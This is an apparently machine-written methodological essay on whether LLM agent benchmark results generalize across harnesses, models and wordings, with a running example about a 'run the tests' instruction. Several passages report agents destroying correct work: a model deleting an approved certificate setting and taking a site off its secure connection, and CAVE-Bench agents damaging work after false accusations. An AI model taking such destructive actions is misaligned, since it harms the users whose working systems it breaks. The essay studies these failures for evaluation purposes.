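| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

A company choosing between finished products can therefore rely on these rankings far more than one choosing a model for its own harness.

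The last column shows the result for unlimited tasks of the same kind. Both task terms vanish from the formula for models, but σ²(model × harness)/n_h remains. The largest gain is 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and adding more would hardly help because the models rank differently under its two harnesses. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the reliability between rankings from two harnesses on that benchmark is only 0.151 (interval 0.004 to 0.577). For CORE-Bench Hard, the estimate is 0.852.

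The harness also influences which tasks an agent solves, even when the overall score stays similar. In the pooled data, there was an 84% probability that the task × harness variance was larger than the task × model variance.

### Why pooling benchmarks helps

Hardy and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all nine HAL benchmarks. It adds terms for the benchmark, including one for LLMs that do unusually well on a particular benchmark. The formula for a ranking's reliability divides that term's variance by the number of benchmarks.

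The published estimates make it possible to trace the benefit. The variances are about 0.61 for models, 0.27 for model × benchmark, 0.13 for model × harness and 0.30 for the combination of all three. With one harness, one benchmark and plenty of tasks, the coefficient is about

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.47

With nine benchmarks, the second and fourth terms in the denominator shrink to a ninth of their size, and the coefficient rises to about 0.76. Hardy and colleagues' own projections, which keep the number of tasks constant, are 0.44 and 0.75. The Harbor Index data show the same qualitative pattern.

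Spreading tasks over benchmarks can also save money. The full HAL evaluation costs more than $47,000, while a balanced selection of tasks would give about the same reliability for $19,000. Using 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach a coefficient of about 0.71 for $8,144, which is 83% less than the full evaluation. These projections assume that a benchmark costs nothing to set up.

Reliability depends on which benchmarks are used as well as how many. When Hardy and colleagues removed one benchmark at a time and refitted their statistical model, reliability fell most without CORE-Bench Hard, which separates strong LLMs from weak ones most clearly. Adding a noisy benchmark would improve reliability much less than adding one that separates LLMs clearly.

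They also tested the pooled ranking on four benchmarks outside the analysis. Its average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with the results on those benchmarks was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by simple average score. The pooled ranking agreed better on all four, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was statistically significant on its own.

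All of this applies to models currently on the leaderboard. If the next generation of models is closer to one another in ability, the model variance will shrink and the same benchmarks will rank them less reliably.

### From rankings to effects

Hardy and colleagues' data can't show how far the effect of the test-running sentence carries, because no two runs differ only by an added instruction. Hardy and colleagues also make no causal claims about replacing one harness with another. But researchers could use the same method after changing both the data and the model.

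The data would need runs with and without the sentence in every harness, on the same tasks. The model would need a second group of terms that apply only to runs with the sentence:

log-odds = (the terms above) + x × (average effect + task + model + harness + wording)

where x is 1 with the sentence and 0 without it. Each term in the second bracket is a departure from the average effect. The harness term there measures whether the sentence works better in some harnesses than in others, and its standard deviation is σ_h on the log-odds scale. Hardy and colleagues' model × harness variance can't take its place. Models could keep exactly the same order in every harness while the sentence helped in half of the harnesses and hurt in the rest.

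A developer will usually want the answer in percentage points. The researcher can use the fitted model to predict the success rate on each task with and without the sentence, then average the differences.

The generalizability coefficient also needs to be reinterpreted, as a measure of how reliably a study ranks the effects of different instructions. A researcher could calculate it for ten instructions, but a single instruction can't be ranked, so the standard error of its average effect and the spread of the effect across conditions are more useful in that case.

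### Estimating a variance from two or three harnesses

The worked example assumed that σ_h was 8 points. In practice the researcher has to estimate it from the harnesses in the study, and a few harnesses give a very poor estimate. If the true effects in different harnesses follow a normal distribution, and the observed standard deviation is 8 points with no other noise, the 95% intervals are:

| Harnesses | Interval for σ_h | Margin of error for the average effect |
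|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 to 255 points | ±72 points |
| 3 | 4.2 to 50 points | ±20 points |
| 5 | 4.8 to 23 points | ±9.9 points |
| 10 | 5.5 to 15 points | ±5.7 points |
| 20 | 6.1 to 12 points | ±3.7 points |

An effect on a success rate can't vary by 255 points, so the interval for two harnesses hardly limits σ_h. Two harnesses provide only one difference, and if they happen to be similar, the effect will be almost the same in both even if it varies widely across others. The margin of error in the last column is much wider than the usual two standard errors because it has to allow for a poor estimate of σ_h.

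Hardy and colleagues had only two or three harnesses for each benchmark, which made the effect of the harness hard to estimate. On GAIA, the two harnesses accounted for 2%, 3%, 4%, 19% or 47% of the variation in scores, depending on which of five statistical methods they used. When they pooled all nine benchmarks, they estimated the standard deviation across tasks precisely (2.25 to 2.58 in log-odds, from 1,117 tasks), but the interval for harnesses ran from 0.06 to 1.74. Eleven of the 13 harnesses appeared on only one benchmark, so their effects are difficult to separate from the benchmark's, and the estimate is less precise than 13 harnesses would normally give.

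Anand had the same difficulty with a larger sample. The estimate of the smallest detectable difference between two systems was accurate to about 7%, because it used tens of thousands of judgments. The estimate of the variance between systems used a few dozen systems, and its interval was wider than the estimate itself.

A researcher with two harnesses can still report the standard error for several values of σ_h. Without the noise from tasks and runs, it would be 2.8 points for a σ_h of 4, 5.7 for 8 and 11.3 for 16. Readers who know more harnesses can then judge which value is plausible.

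### Carrying an effect to a new mix of tasks

Sometimes a developer's setting contains the same kinds of condition as the study in different proportions. Suppose the sentence adds 2 points on easy bugs and 12 on hard ones. In a study with 80% easy bugs, the average effect is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 points

A developer whose bugs are 30% easy and 70% hard should expect

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 12 = 9 points

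This is called reweighting. In general, it multiplies the effect in each group of tasks by that group's share in the new setting, then adds the results. The developer only has to count easy and hard bugs, without running an experiment.

The new estimate is less precise than the old one. If the study had 200 bugs and the measured effect on a single bug had a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error would be 2.8 points for the original mix and 4.5 for the new one. The new average depends mostly on the study's 40 hard bugs, so the 200 bugs give about the same precision as 78 drawn from the developer's own mix.

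Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such a transfer is justified. They call an effect transportable if researchers can validly apply it from an experiment to a new population that they can observe but not experiment on. Their method starts with a diagram of what influences what. In the running example, arrows would run from the added sentence, the difficulty of the bug and the speed of the tests to whether the agent succeeds. The researcher then marks every place where the new setting might differ from the study.

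If only the mix of easy and hard bugs differs, reweighting by difficulty is enough. If the developer's tests are also slower, the 12-point gain on hard bugs may no longer hold, and the researcher has to group the tasks by test speed as well. Pearl and Bareinboim provide procedures for determining from the diagram, before anyone collects data, whether a transfer is possible and which measurements it needs from each setting. An earlier article by Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for transfer, so if a diagram fails it, the effect in the new setting can't be calculated from the same information.

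In this simple case, reweighting depends on several assumptions:

- Within each group, the effect is the same in the study as in the new setting. A bug that is hard because the code is intricate may not respond like one that is hard because its description is vague.
- The researcher and the developer sort bugs into groups in the same way.
- The sentence can't change which group a bug belongs to. Sorting by the number of tests the agent ran would break this rule, because the sentence affects that number.
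- Every group in the new setting also appears in the study.

The study's data can't confirm the first assumption, since nobody has measured the effect in the new setting. A small trial there could show whether the assumption fails badly. A trial on 50 of the developer's own hard bugs, with the same standard deviation of 40 points, would give a standard error of 5.7 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a predicted gain of 12 points from an actual loss of 10, but not from an actual gain of 6.

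The reweighting arithmetic is older than the diagrams. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Dana Mackenzie claimed that their method could establish validity in situations that would once have seemed hopeless. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2019) replied in *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* that statisticians already handled such cases with interactions, multilevel models and poststratification, which is another name for this kind of reweighting. Both approaches give 9 points for a developer with easy and hard bugs, but drawing the diagram also requires the researcher to state why difficulty is the only difference that matters.

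### Conditions that nobody tested

Suppose 20% of the developer's bugs come from projects with no tests, which the study didn't include. Another 30% are easy bugs and 50% are hard bugs, both of the kinds the study did include. These two groups contribute 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 6.6 points to the average effect. The remaining 20% contributes 0.2 times an unmeasured effect, which could in principle be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, so the average could be anywhere from −13.4 to +26.6 points.

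More data from the study would not narrow that range, because the missing group would have a weight of zero in any reweighting of the study's tasks. Knowledge from elsewhere can. If the developer is sure that the sentence can't help without tests and would lower performance by at most 5 points through wasted steps, the average lies between 5.6 and 6.6.

For a new harness, a researcher may be willing to assume that it resembles the tested ones. If σ_h is known to be 8 points, the uncertainty about the effect in a third harness comes from the error in the average of the first two (5.7 points) and the third harness's departure from the average (8 points), which combine to give 9.8 points. With an average effect of +4, a 95% range for the third harness is about −15 to +23. Even with hundreds of tested harnesses, the range would be about −12 to +20, because the next harness would still differ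 from the average. A developer can therefore know the average effect precisely and still be unsure whether the sentence will help in a particular harness.

If the new harness is of a different kind, even that range has no basis. For example, results from ten harnesses that each run a single agent provide little evidence about the effect in one that divides the work among twenty agents.

### Four designs and their costs

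A study can cover more conditions without covering every combination of them. For example, a researcher might have 200 bugs and want to sample both harnesses and wordings. The table uses the same standard deviations as before (20 points between tasks, 8 between harnesses and 60 for a pair of runs), with 5 points between wordings. Each run costs $1, and setting up a harness costs $1,000 in engineering time.

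| Design | Harnesses | Wordings | Runs | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | 4 | 6 | 5,600 | $9,600 | 5.0 points |
| Partial crossing | 4 | 6 | 3,200 | $7,200 | 5.0 points |
| Random assignment | 4 | 6 | 1,600 | $5,600 | 5.2 points |
| Random assignment | 10 | 10 | 1,600 | $11,600 | 3.9 points |

In full crossing, the agent attempts every bug in every harness with each of the six wordings, and once without any. This design gives the most detail. It estimates each wording's effect in each harness with a standard error of 4.5 points, so the researcher can tell whether a particular combination fails badly.

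Partial crossing leaves out some combinations, so here each wording runs in only two of the four harnesses. The standard error hardly changes, because the number of harnesses limits it. But the combinations must overlap. If three wordings ran only in harnesses A and B and the other three only in C and D, nobody could tell whether a difference between the two sets of results came from the harnesses or the wordings. In the HAL data, a few shared harnesses and nine models that appear on every benchmark provide this overlap.

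With random assignment, the researcher draws a harness and a wording at random for each of 800 pairs of runs, and uses that harness for both runs in the pair. With four harnesses, this gives nearly the same standard error as full crossing for less than a third of the runs. Drawing from ten harnesses and ten wordings lowers the standard error to 3.9 points, which full crossing with four harnesses could never reach. But each of the 100 combinations then has only about eight pairs of runs, so the estimate of its own effect has a standard error of 22 points.

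Baribault, Donkin and colleagues (2018), in *Metastudies for robust tests of theory*, proposed this approach for psychology. In their example, an experiment flashes a symbol on a screen and tests whether people still notice it when strings of other symbols come just before and after. The experiment must show the symbol both with and without those strings, but the choice of symbol is largely arbitrary. Baribault and colleagues draw a new symbol at random whenever they can, where most researchers would pick one and keep it, and they do the same for many other details. They applied the method to a study of subliminal priming, in which people see a stimulus too briefly to be aware of it.

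The result is many tiny experiments, each too weak to show anything alone, which a multilevel model combines. Baribault and colleagues argue that adding variations helps such a test more than adding data points. For the test-running sentence, the researcher would keep the request to run tests but vary its phrasing, its position and the harness. The claim covers only the range from which these variations are drawn, and Baribault and colleagues leave that range to the researcher's judgment. They also warn that a simple test of the average can mislead if the effect varies greatly between the tiny experiments, so the researcher should estimate that variation too.

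Drawing conditions at random gives some more runs than others by chance, and rotating through them avoids this. When Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues assigned five judges in rotation instead of at random, with five judgments per question, the variance of the scores on one benchmark fell by about 27% to 40%. The benefit is largest in small studies. It would be smaller for an effect measured in pairs, where any advantage a harness gives to both runs in a pair already cancels.

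The remaining option, which needs no extra runs, is to test the statistical model on whole conditions held out from the fit. With ten harnesses, the researcher fits the model to nine, predicts the effect in the tenth and repeats this for each harness in turn. Holding out a random tenth of the runs would be a much easier test, since the fit would already include data from every harness. The transfers between model pairs in Zhou and colleagues' persona study were a test of the harder kind, and most of them failed. If the prediction errors are much larger than expected from σ_h, the harnesses differ in ways that the statistical model does not capture. With only harnesses A and B, the researcher would use A alone to predict a gain of 10 points in B, where the sentence causes a loss of 2.

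## Writing a claim that the evidence supports

In the running example, the sentence "run the tests before you finish" raised the agent's score by 10 points in harness A and lowered it by 2 in harness B. The researcher can't conclude from this that telling coding agents to run their tests generally makes them fix more bugs, because the agent in harness B fixed no more bugs with the sentence than without it. The results do support some narrower claims, and the evidence needed depends on the kind of claim.

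### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "This can happen" | one soundly measured configuration | a fault in that study, or failed repeats of it |
| "It helps on average" | effects from a defined set of conditions, with weights | an average of zero or less over that set |
| "A is better than B" | the difference between A and B in each condition | B ahead in a condition that the claim covers |
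| "It works by this mechanism" | a test that blocks the mechanism | the same effect with the mechanism blocked |
| "It has no effect" | narrow intervals in every condition covered | an effect larger than the stated bound |

A single run can show that an event is possible, but not how often it happens. In one run described in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that an approved certificate setting had no replacement, deleted it anyway and took the website off its secure connection. So an agent can damage correct work despite evidence it has recognised. Showing that an effect is possible takes a comparison with enough runs to rule out chance, but this can be done in one configuration.

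The psychologist Douglas Mook defended studies of this kind in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). He argued that many laboratory experiments use artificial conditions to test a theory's prediction or to show what can happen, rather than to estimate what happens outside the laboratory. One of his examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth figure more than to a wire figure that gave milk. This counted against the theory that infants become attached to whatever feeds them, whether or not laboratory monkeys resemble wild ones. In the same way, a result from harness B alone could refute the theory that a reminder to run tests always helps. Mook's defence does not cover a researcher who measures a gain in harness A and then recommends the reminder to every developer.

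An average effect depends on which conditions it covers and how much weight each one gets, so a claim about it is not definite until the researcher states both. For example, the 4-point average for the test-running sentence weights the two harnesses equally, as if developers used them equally often.

To rank two interventions, a researcher has to compare them with each other, not just with no intervention. In CAVE-Bench, the live-signal gate and the irreversible-action gate both reduced harm in all eight combinations of model and harness. The live-signal gate left less harm than the other gate in five combinations and more in three. A researcher can therefore claim that both gates reduced harm in every combination tested, but that the live-signal gate did better only in the pooled average and in five of the eight combinations.

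When writers make claims about mechanisms, they often confuse the effect of an instruction with the effect of the requested behaviour. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes the effect of assigning people to have AI from the effect on those who use it, and recommends reporting the two separately. For agents, the corresponding distinction is between the effect of adding a sentence that tells them to run the tests and the effect of running the tests. Suppose agents in harness A run the tests in 50% of runs without the sentence and 90% with it, and the success rate rises by 10 percentage points. If the sentence helps only by making agents run the tests more often, the whole gain comes from the additional 40% of runs, and testing raises the success rate in those runs by 10/0.4, or 25 points.

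The 25-point figure would be wrong if the sentence also made agents read the code more carefully. The researcher could check by disabling the test command in both arms. If the sentence still added 10 points, running the tests could not explain those 10 points. Comparing runs where agents happened to use the tests with runs where they didn't would be less informative, because agents may test more often on easier bugs.

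Supporting a claim of no effect takes many runs. With a success rate near 50%, about 390 independent runs per arm give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 2 points in either direction requires about 10,700 runs per arm. Those runs cover only one configuration. An effect of +10 points in half of all harnesses and −10 points in the other half averages zero, so the researcher needs a bound for each harness that the claim covers.

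### From a result to a scope statement

A scope statement is the part of a claim that says for which conditions it is asserted, and on what evidence. A researcher can write one in six steps:

1. Name the conditions in which readers are likely to use the result.
2. Write down the study's setting for each of the eight entries in a configuration.
3. Mark each entry as varied, held fixed or unknown.
4. State the lowest and highest effect across the conditions that varied, with intervals.
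5. Say which extensions to other conditions rest on argument instead of data.
6. Name a result that would refute the claim.

In the running example, the likely readers are developers who use harness A, harness B or something similar. The entries look like this:

| Entry | Setting in the study | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 reported bugs from open-source projects | varied |
| Model | one version, at one reasoning-effort setting | fixed |
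| Harness | A and B | varied, but B's built-in instructions are unknown |
| Wording | one exact sentence, at the end of the opening instructions | fixed |
| Comparison arm | the same instructions without the sentence | fixed |
| Evaluator | hidden tests for each bug | fixed |
| Aggregation rule | mean over three runs, with crashes counted as failures | fixed |
| Observation horizon | 100 steps | fixed |

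In the table, harness B is a hypothetical commercial product whose maker does not publish the instructions the harness sends to the model. Those instructions may already ask for tests, which would help explain the result, so the researcher should mark them as unknown rather than leave them out.

The researcher can vary some fixed entries without new runs, for example by recalculating the effect with crashes left out or having a second evaluator score the saved code. Testing a different model or wording would need new runs.

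The observed effects also need intervals. With the standard deviations assumed in the last section (20 points between tasks and 60 for a pair of runs), three pairs of runs on each of 200 bugs give a 95% interval of about 5.5 points either way. The interval is then about 4 to 16 points in harness A and −8 to +4 in harness B, so the researcher can't conclude that the sentence does harm in harness B. The evidence better supports the claim that the effect differs between the harnesses, because the 12-point difference has an interval of roughly 4 to 20 points.

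These pieces fit into a template:

> Adding [wording] to [model] in [harness] changed [outcome] on [tasks] by [effect and interval] within [observation horizon], compared with [comparison arm]. [Evaluator] scored the outcome, and we combined the scores using [aggregation rule]. Across [entries that varied], the effect ranged from [lowest] to [highest]. It should also hold for [other conditions] because [argument], but this is untested. [Result] would refute the claim.

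Its opening sentence adapts a template from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which is meant for trials with people. The template has slots for the population and task, the kind of access to AI, the estimated change with its interval, the alternative and the study period. It ends with a statement that generalization beyond a stated scope requires more evidence. According to the guidelines, being unable to put a claim into this form is a typical sign of overreach.

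The summary about telling coding agents to run their tests then becomes:

> Adding "run the tests before you finish" to otherwise identical instructions raised one model's success rate on 200 reported bugs from open-source projects by 10 percentage points in harness A (95% interval 4 to 16). In harness B, which runs the tests after every edit, the change was −2 points (−8 to +4). Hidden tests scored runs of up to 100 steps, and crashes counted as failures. The sentence should also help this model in other harnesses that leave testing to the model, because it adds a missing check, but the study included only one such harness. A precisely measured gain of less than 2 points in another such harness would refute this prediction.

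Developers can use the longer claim to decide what to check in their own harness, even though few of them have the same model, harness and bugs. The original summary would have led users of harness B to add a sentence that probably does nothing for them. The researcher can shorten the longer claim for an abstract: "A reminder to run tests helped a coding agent in a harness that left testing to the model, but not clearly in one that ran the tests automatically."

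A claim can also be too narrow. *Ten simple rules for getting started with statistics in graduate school* warns that students may focus so much on a study's details that they overlook the wider range of conditions it might represent. Evidence that the study's conditions are typical can justify a broader claim. If the 200 bugs resemble ten thousand others in difficulty and test speed, the researcher has a reason to claim the same average effect for those.

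The direction of an effect may also hold more widely than its size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project in which independent analysts reanalysed data from the social and behavioural sciences. They reached the original qualitative conclusion in 74% of reanalyses but closely matched the original estimate in only 34%. They used the same data as the original studies, so agreement would probably be lower under new conditions.

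The grammar of the short version also matters. *Generics in science communication*, a survey experiment on how people interpret research conclusions, distinguishes bare generics, which are unqualified present-tense claims such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", from past-tense claims and claims hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". "A reminder to run tests improves coding agents" is a bare generic, and it leaves out every condition. Changing "improves" to "may improve" adds doubt, but a developer still wouldn't know in which harness the effect might not hold.

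Researchers can also overstate a result by describing their sample too broadly. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* gives the example of researchers who study male smokers from the United States but call them only "smokers". The same happens when an agent study tests four versions of one company's model and reports results for "LLM agents".

### Rewriting the 74% claim

The abstract of *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* reports that a gate driven by live signals cuts replayed harm by 74%. On average, 34.38% of the replayed events failed without an intervention and 8.88% failed with the gate, a drop of 25.5 points, or 74% of the original figure. The share of runs with any damage fell by the same proportion, from 41.89% to 10.82%, so the result does not depend on which of these two outcomes the researchers chose.

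The arithmetic is right, but the abstract leaves out several entries. It mentions 14 models shortly before the 74%, but the gate was tested on only two, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, in four harnesses each. Across these eight combinations, the relative reduction ranged from 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode) to 88% (the same model in Claude Code). The absolute reduction ranged from 12 to 35 points.

Both of those models do a lot of harm without a gate. Claude Sonnet 5 had a harm score of only 6.2 in Claude Code with no intervention, so the gate could lower it by at most 6.2 points.

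The tasks are a more serious limit because every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, so an agent that leaves the work alone always does well. In real use, some accusations are correct, and a gate that holds back destructive commands could also delay a necessary repair. The researchers suggest extending the design to justified accusations, but they have not measured this effect.

They also excluded runs that failed because of the model, and runs in which the agent was supposed to do some work first but never got it right. The 74% therefore applies to work that was correct when the accusation arrived. A fuller claim would be:

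In CAVE-Bench, someone falsely blames an agent for a fault in correct work. Adding a gate that blocked destructive commands after signs of a false confession lowered the same agents' average share of failed events from 34% to 9%. These figures pool GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses, where the relative reduction ranged from 48% to 88%. The benchmark does not test whether the gate also blocks justified repairs.

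An abstract has less room, but "cut harm from false accusations by 48% to 88% across two models and four harnesses" is hardly longer than the original.

### When the words say more than the statistics

Herbert Clark criticized psychologists who generalize from a few words, and the same criticism applies to the titles of papers. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes a hypothetical brain-imaging study of six words, such as "chair" and "speak". The study's title could list the six words or refer to nouns and verbs in general. Most researchers would choose the general title because it is more interesting.

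In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extended the complaint beyond words, arguing that psychologists also generalize to new tasks and research sites without treating the ones they tested as a sample. This raises the rate of false positives and often produces sweeping conclusions with no meaningful connection to the quantities that the statistics estimate. He considered this mismatch central to many of psychology's problems, including the failure of many findings to replicate.

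One of his examples is a large replication of the finding that people who describe a face in words become worse at recognising it. Dozens of laboratories took part, but all showed participants the same video of a robbery. Adding laboratories made the estimate for that video more precise but could not show whether the effect would appear with another video. Similarly, running a benchmark ten thousand times with one wording cannot show whether the result would hold with another wording.

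The journal published 38 commentaries on the article. In *There is no generalizability crisis*, Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Necip Tunç argued that nobody can define the full set of ways to study a psychological concept, so researchers can't sample from it. They added that scientists can judge how general a finding is in other ways, such as deriving predictions from a theory and trying to refute them. Donkin, Szollosi and Bramley similarly argued that general conclusions come from theories that explain what different cases have in common, not from observing an effect in many settings.

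In *Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability*, Bear and Phillips argue that the statistical remedy is a mistake because it models differences between conditions as random draws, when they are often systematic. The running example supports their argument. If we treat harnesses A and B as random draws, the effect in a third harness could plausibly lie anywhere from −15 to +23 points, as calculated in the last section. A developer who thinks that automatic test runs caused the difference could make a much more precise prediction by checking whether the third harness has them.

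That prediction could still be wrong, because A and B may differ in many other ways. The replies therefore help the researcher argue for an extension better, but the researcher should still label the extension as an argument until someone tests it. Yarkoni's point about language also still largely holds. To write about "coding agents" in general, a researcher needs either results from varied agents or a theory that has survived attempts to refute it.

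### Constraints on generality

*Constraints on Generality* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) recommends that every empirical paper include a statement of the conditions under which its authors expect the result to hold. *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* describes this statement as a structured replacement for the usual limitations section. In it, researchers identify which features of the participants, materials, procedures and context they consider necessary for the effect and which they consider irrelevant. They should also list "known unknowns", such as conditions that might matter but that they did not vary.

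For the test-running sentence, the researcher might say that the project must have tests that finish within the step limit, and that the harness must leave testing to the model. They might list the programming language as irrelevant and the reasoning-effort setting as unknown. Other researchers can then tell what kind of replication they are running. If the sentence fails in another programming language, that result contradicts the researcher's statement, but a failure in a harness that runs the tests automatically does not.

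Some would object that any detail might matter, so the list of conditions would never end. Social psychologists had a similar argument decades ago. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes Epstein's doubt that even a replicable result would hold across minor variations in the stimulus. Gergen argued that social findings aren't stable over time, a view Schlenker criticised as unduly pessimistic.

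The researcher only has to list a detail if another study found that it changed an effect, if it could plausibly affect the mechanism, or if it is an obvious difference between the study and the setups of its likely users. Automatic test runs meet all three criteria, and the name of the project folder normally meets none. For everything else, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay suggest that the researcher state that they have no reason to believe other features matter. If someone later finds that the folder name does matter, that statement was wrong and the researcher can correct it.

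A researcher can also vary many small details at random, as Baribault and colleagues proposed. The measured spread then includes the combined influence of those details, so the claim can cover them without naming each one.

Such statements could also turn into boilerplate. "These results may not generalize to other models" would fit almost any agent paper, so it gives readers no useful information. *Network Models for Assessing the Co‐occurrence Between Stuttering and ADHD*, a 2026 study, has a more specific statement, which limits the findings to English-speaking adults assessed with three named tests. The patterns are expected to apply best to people recruited from universities, online ADHD forums and stuttering self-help groups. They are not assumed to apply to children, other measures, or other languages and cultures.

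That statement is much more informative than the usual disclaimer, but only part of it could turn out to be wrong. A different pattern in a similar group of adults would contradict it, while no result in children could, because it makes no prediction about them. A useful rule would require agent studies to make at least one prediction about an untested condition, such as "the sentence will add less than 3 points in any harness that runs the tests automatically".

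Zhang and colleagues say an experiment could refute their thesis about harnesses if the choice of model caused more variance than the choice of harness. But they claim only that the harness "often" matters as much as the model or more, and a single contrary experiment can't refute that. They also limit the thesis to models of similar strength, a restriction loose enough for a defender to dismiss many counterexamples. Stating a number of benchmarks and a maximum gap in strength between models would make the test stricter.

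Incentives may be a bigger obstacle to stating how far a finding generalizes than the wording of the statement. *Some culture is hiding in plain sight in research on child development* reports that explicit discussions of generality are rare in child development research. It argues that researchers benefit from staying ambiguous, for example by writing about "children" in general. It leaves editors and journals to decide where discussions of generality should appear. Agent researchers have a similar incentive, because a title about "LLM agents" will interest more readers than one about two models.

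### What current proposals would make researchers report

A scope statement needs a good record of the evaluation to support it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the work for *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they knew that the harnesses differed but still could not decide which score to cite.

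One paper developed a record with five fields: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the model settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. It then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how much of this information they disclosed. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and the four papers on older, non-agent benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers disclosed the cost of its runs, and none fully identified the software environment in a way that later changes could not alter.

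One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some decisions were debatable. The original SWE-bench paper scored zero on the harness field because it tested models directly with a prompt, but another auditor might have marked the field as not applicable. The scores measure disclosure, so a badly designed study could still get full marks.

Zhang and colleagues propose a harness card to accompany every agent benchmark result. It covers execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. The guidelines for trials with people are broader, with 33 items. The table shows which of the eight entries the main categories of each proposal cover:

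| Entry | Harness card | Five-field run record | Guidelines for trials with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | no | version and subset | yes, with the participants |
| Model | no | name, settings and run date | version and settings |
| Harness | yes | yes | partly, such as the interface |
| Wording | only how the context is managed | system prompt | prompts |
| Comparison arm | no | no | yes, with a justification |
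| Evaluator | no | grader version | yes, with evidence of validity |
| Aggregation rule | no | yes | partly, such as exclusions and missing data |
| Observation horizon | step budget | stopping rule | study period |

The harness card covers the fewest entries because it is meant to supplement a benchmark result, which would normally include the names of the tasks and the model. Its verification category refers to the checks that an agent's harness makes during a run, not to the evaluator that scores the run afterwards.

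The run record is the most useful of the three for reconstructing a benchmark score. But its wording field covers only the system prompt, so the record could omit a sentence in the user's message or a project file.

The trial guidelines are the only proposal in the table to require a description of the comparison arm. Researchers following them should justify their choice of comparison, such as no tool, a placebo interface, another tool or standard practice. The guidelines also set the threshold for new causal claims at p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. They have not yet gone through systematic community review or pilot use, so nobody knows whether following them improves studies. They were written for experiments in which people use AI, so some items, such as informed consent, do not apply to agent runs.

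Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, propose that researchers hold conditions constant as well as report them. Researchers would compare models using the same harness, a reproducible environment and the same method of measurement, while each benchmark kept its own tasks. To show how much harnesses currently differ, the paper compares the prompts of two that test tool use. One prompt has about 200 words and only sets the output format, while the other has about 2,000 and adds worked examples, planning and replanning.

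Using the same harness for every model makes a comparison between models fairer, but it gives a developer no information about other harnesses. If every researcher had used harness A, they would agree that the test-running sentence adds 10 points, and nobody would know that it doesn't help in harness B. Zhu, Sun and colleagues limit their proposal to comparisons between models and want the harnesses of commercial agents to keep changing. Zhang and colleagues accept either a fixed harness or deliberately varied harnesses, provided that researchers disclose which ones they used. Researchers need to vary the harness to find out how widely an intervention's effect holds across harnesses.

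The harness card and the run record omit the comparison arm because they describe scores rather than effects. A researcher studying an intervention can supply it by publishing two complete run records, one for each arm. For the test-running sentence, the instructions in the two records should differ by exactly six words. If the model version or the run dates also differ, readers can see that something else may have caused the effect.
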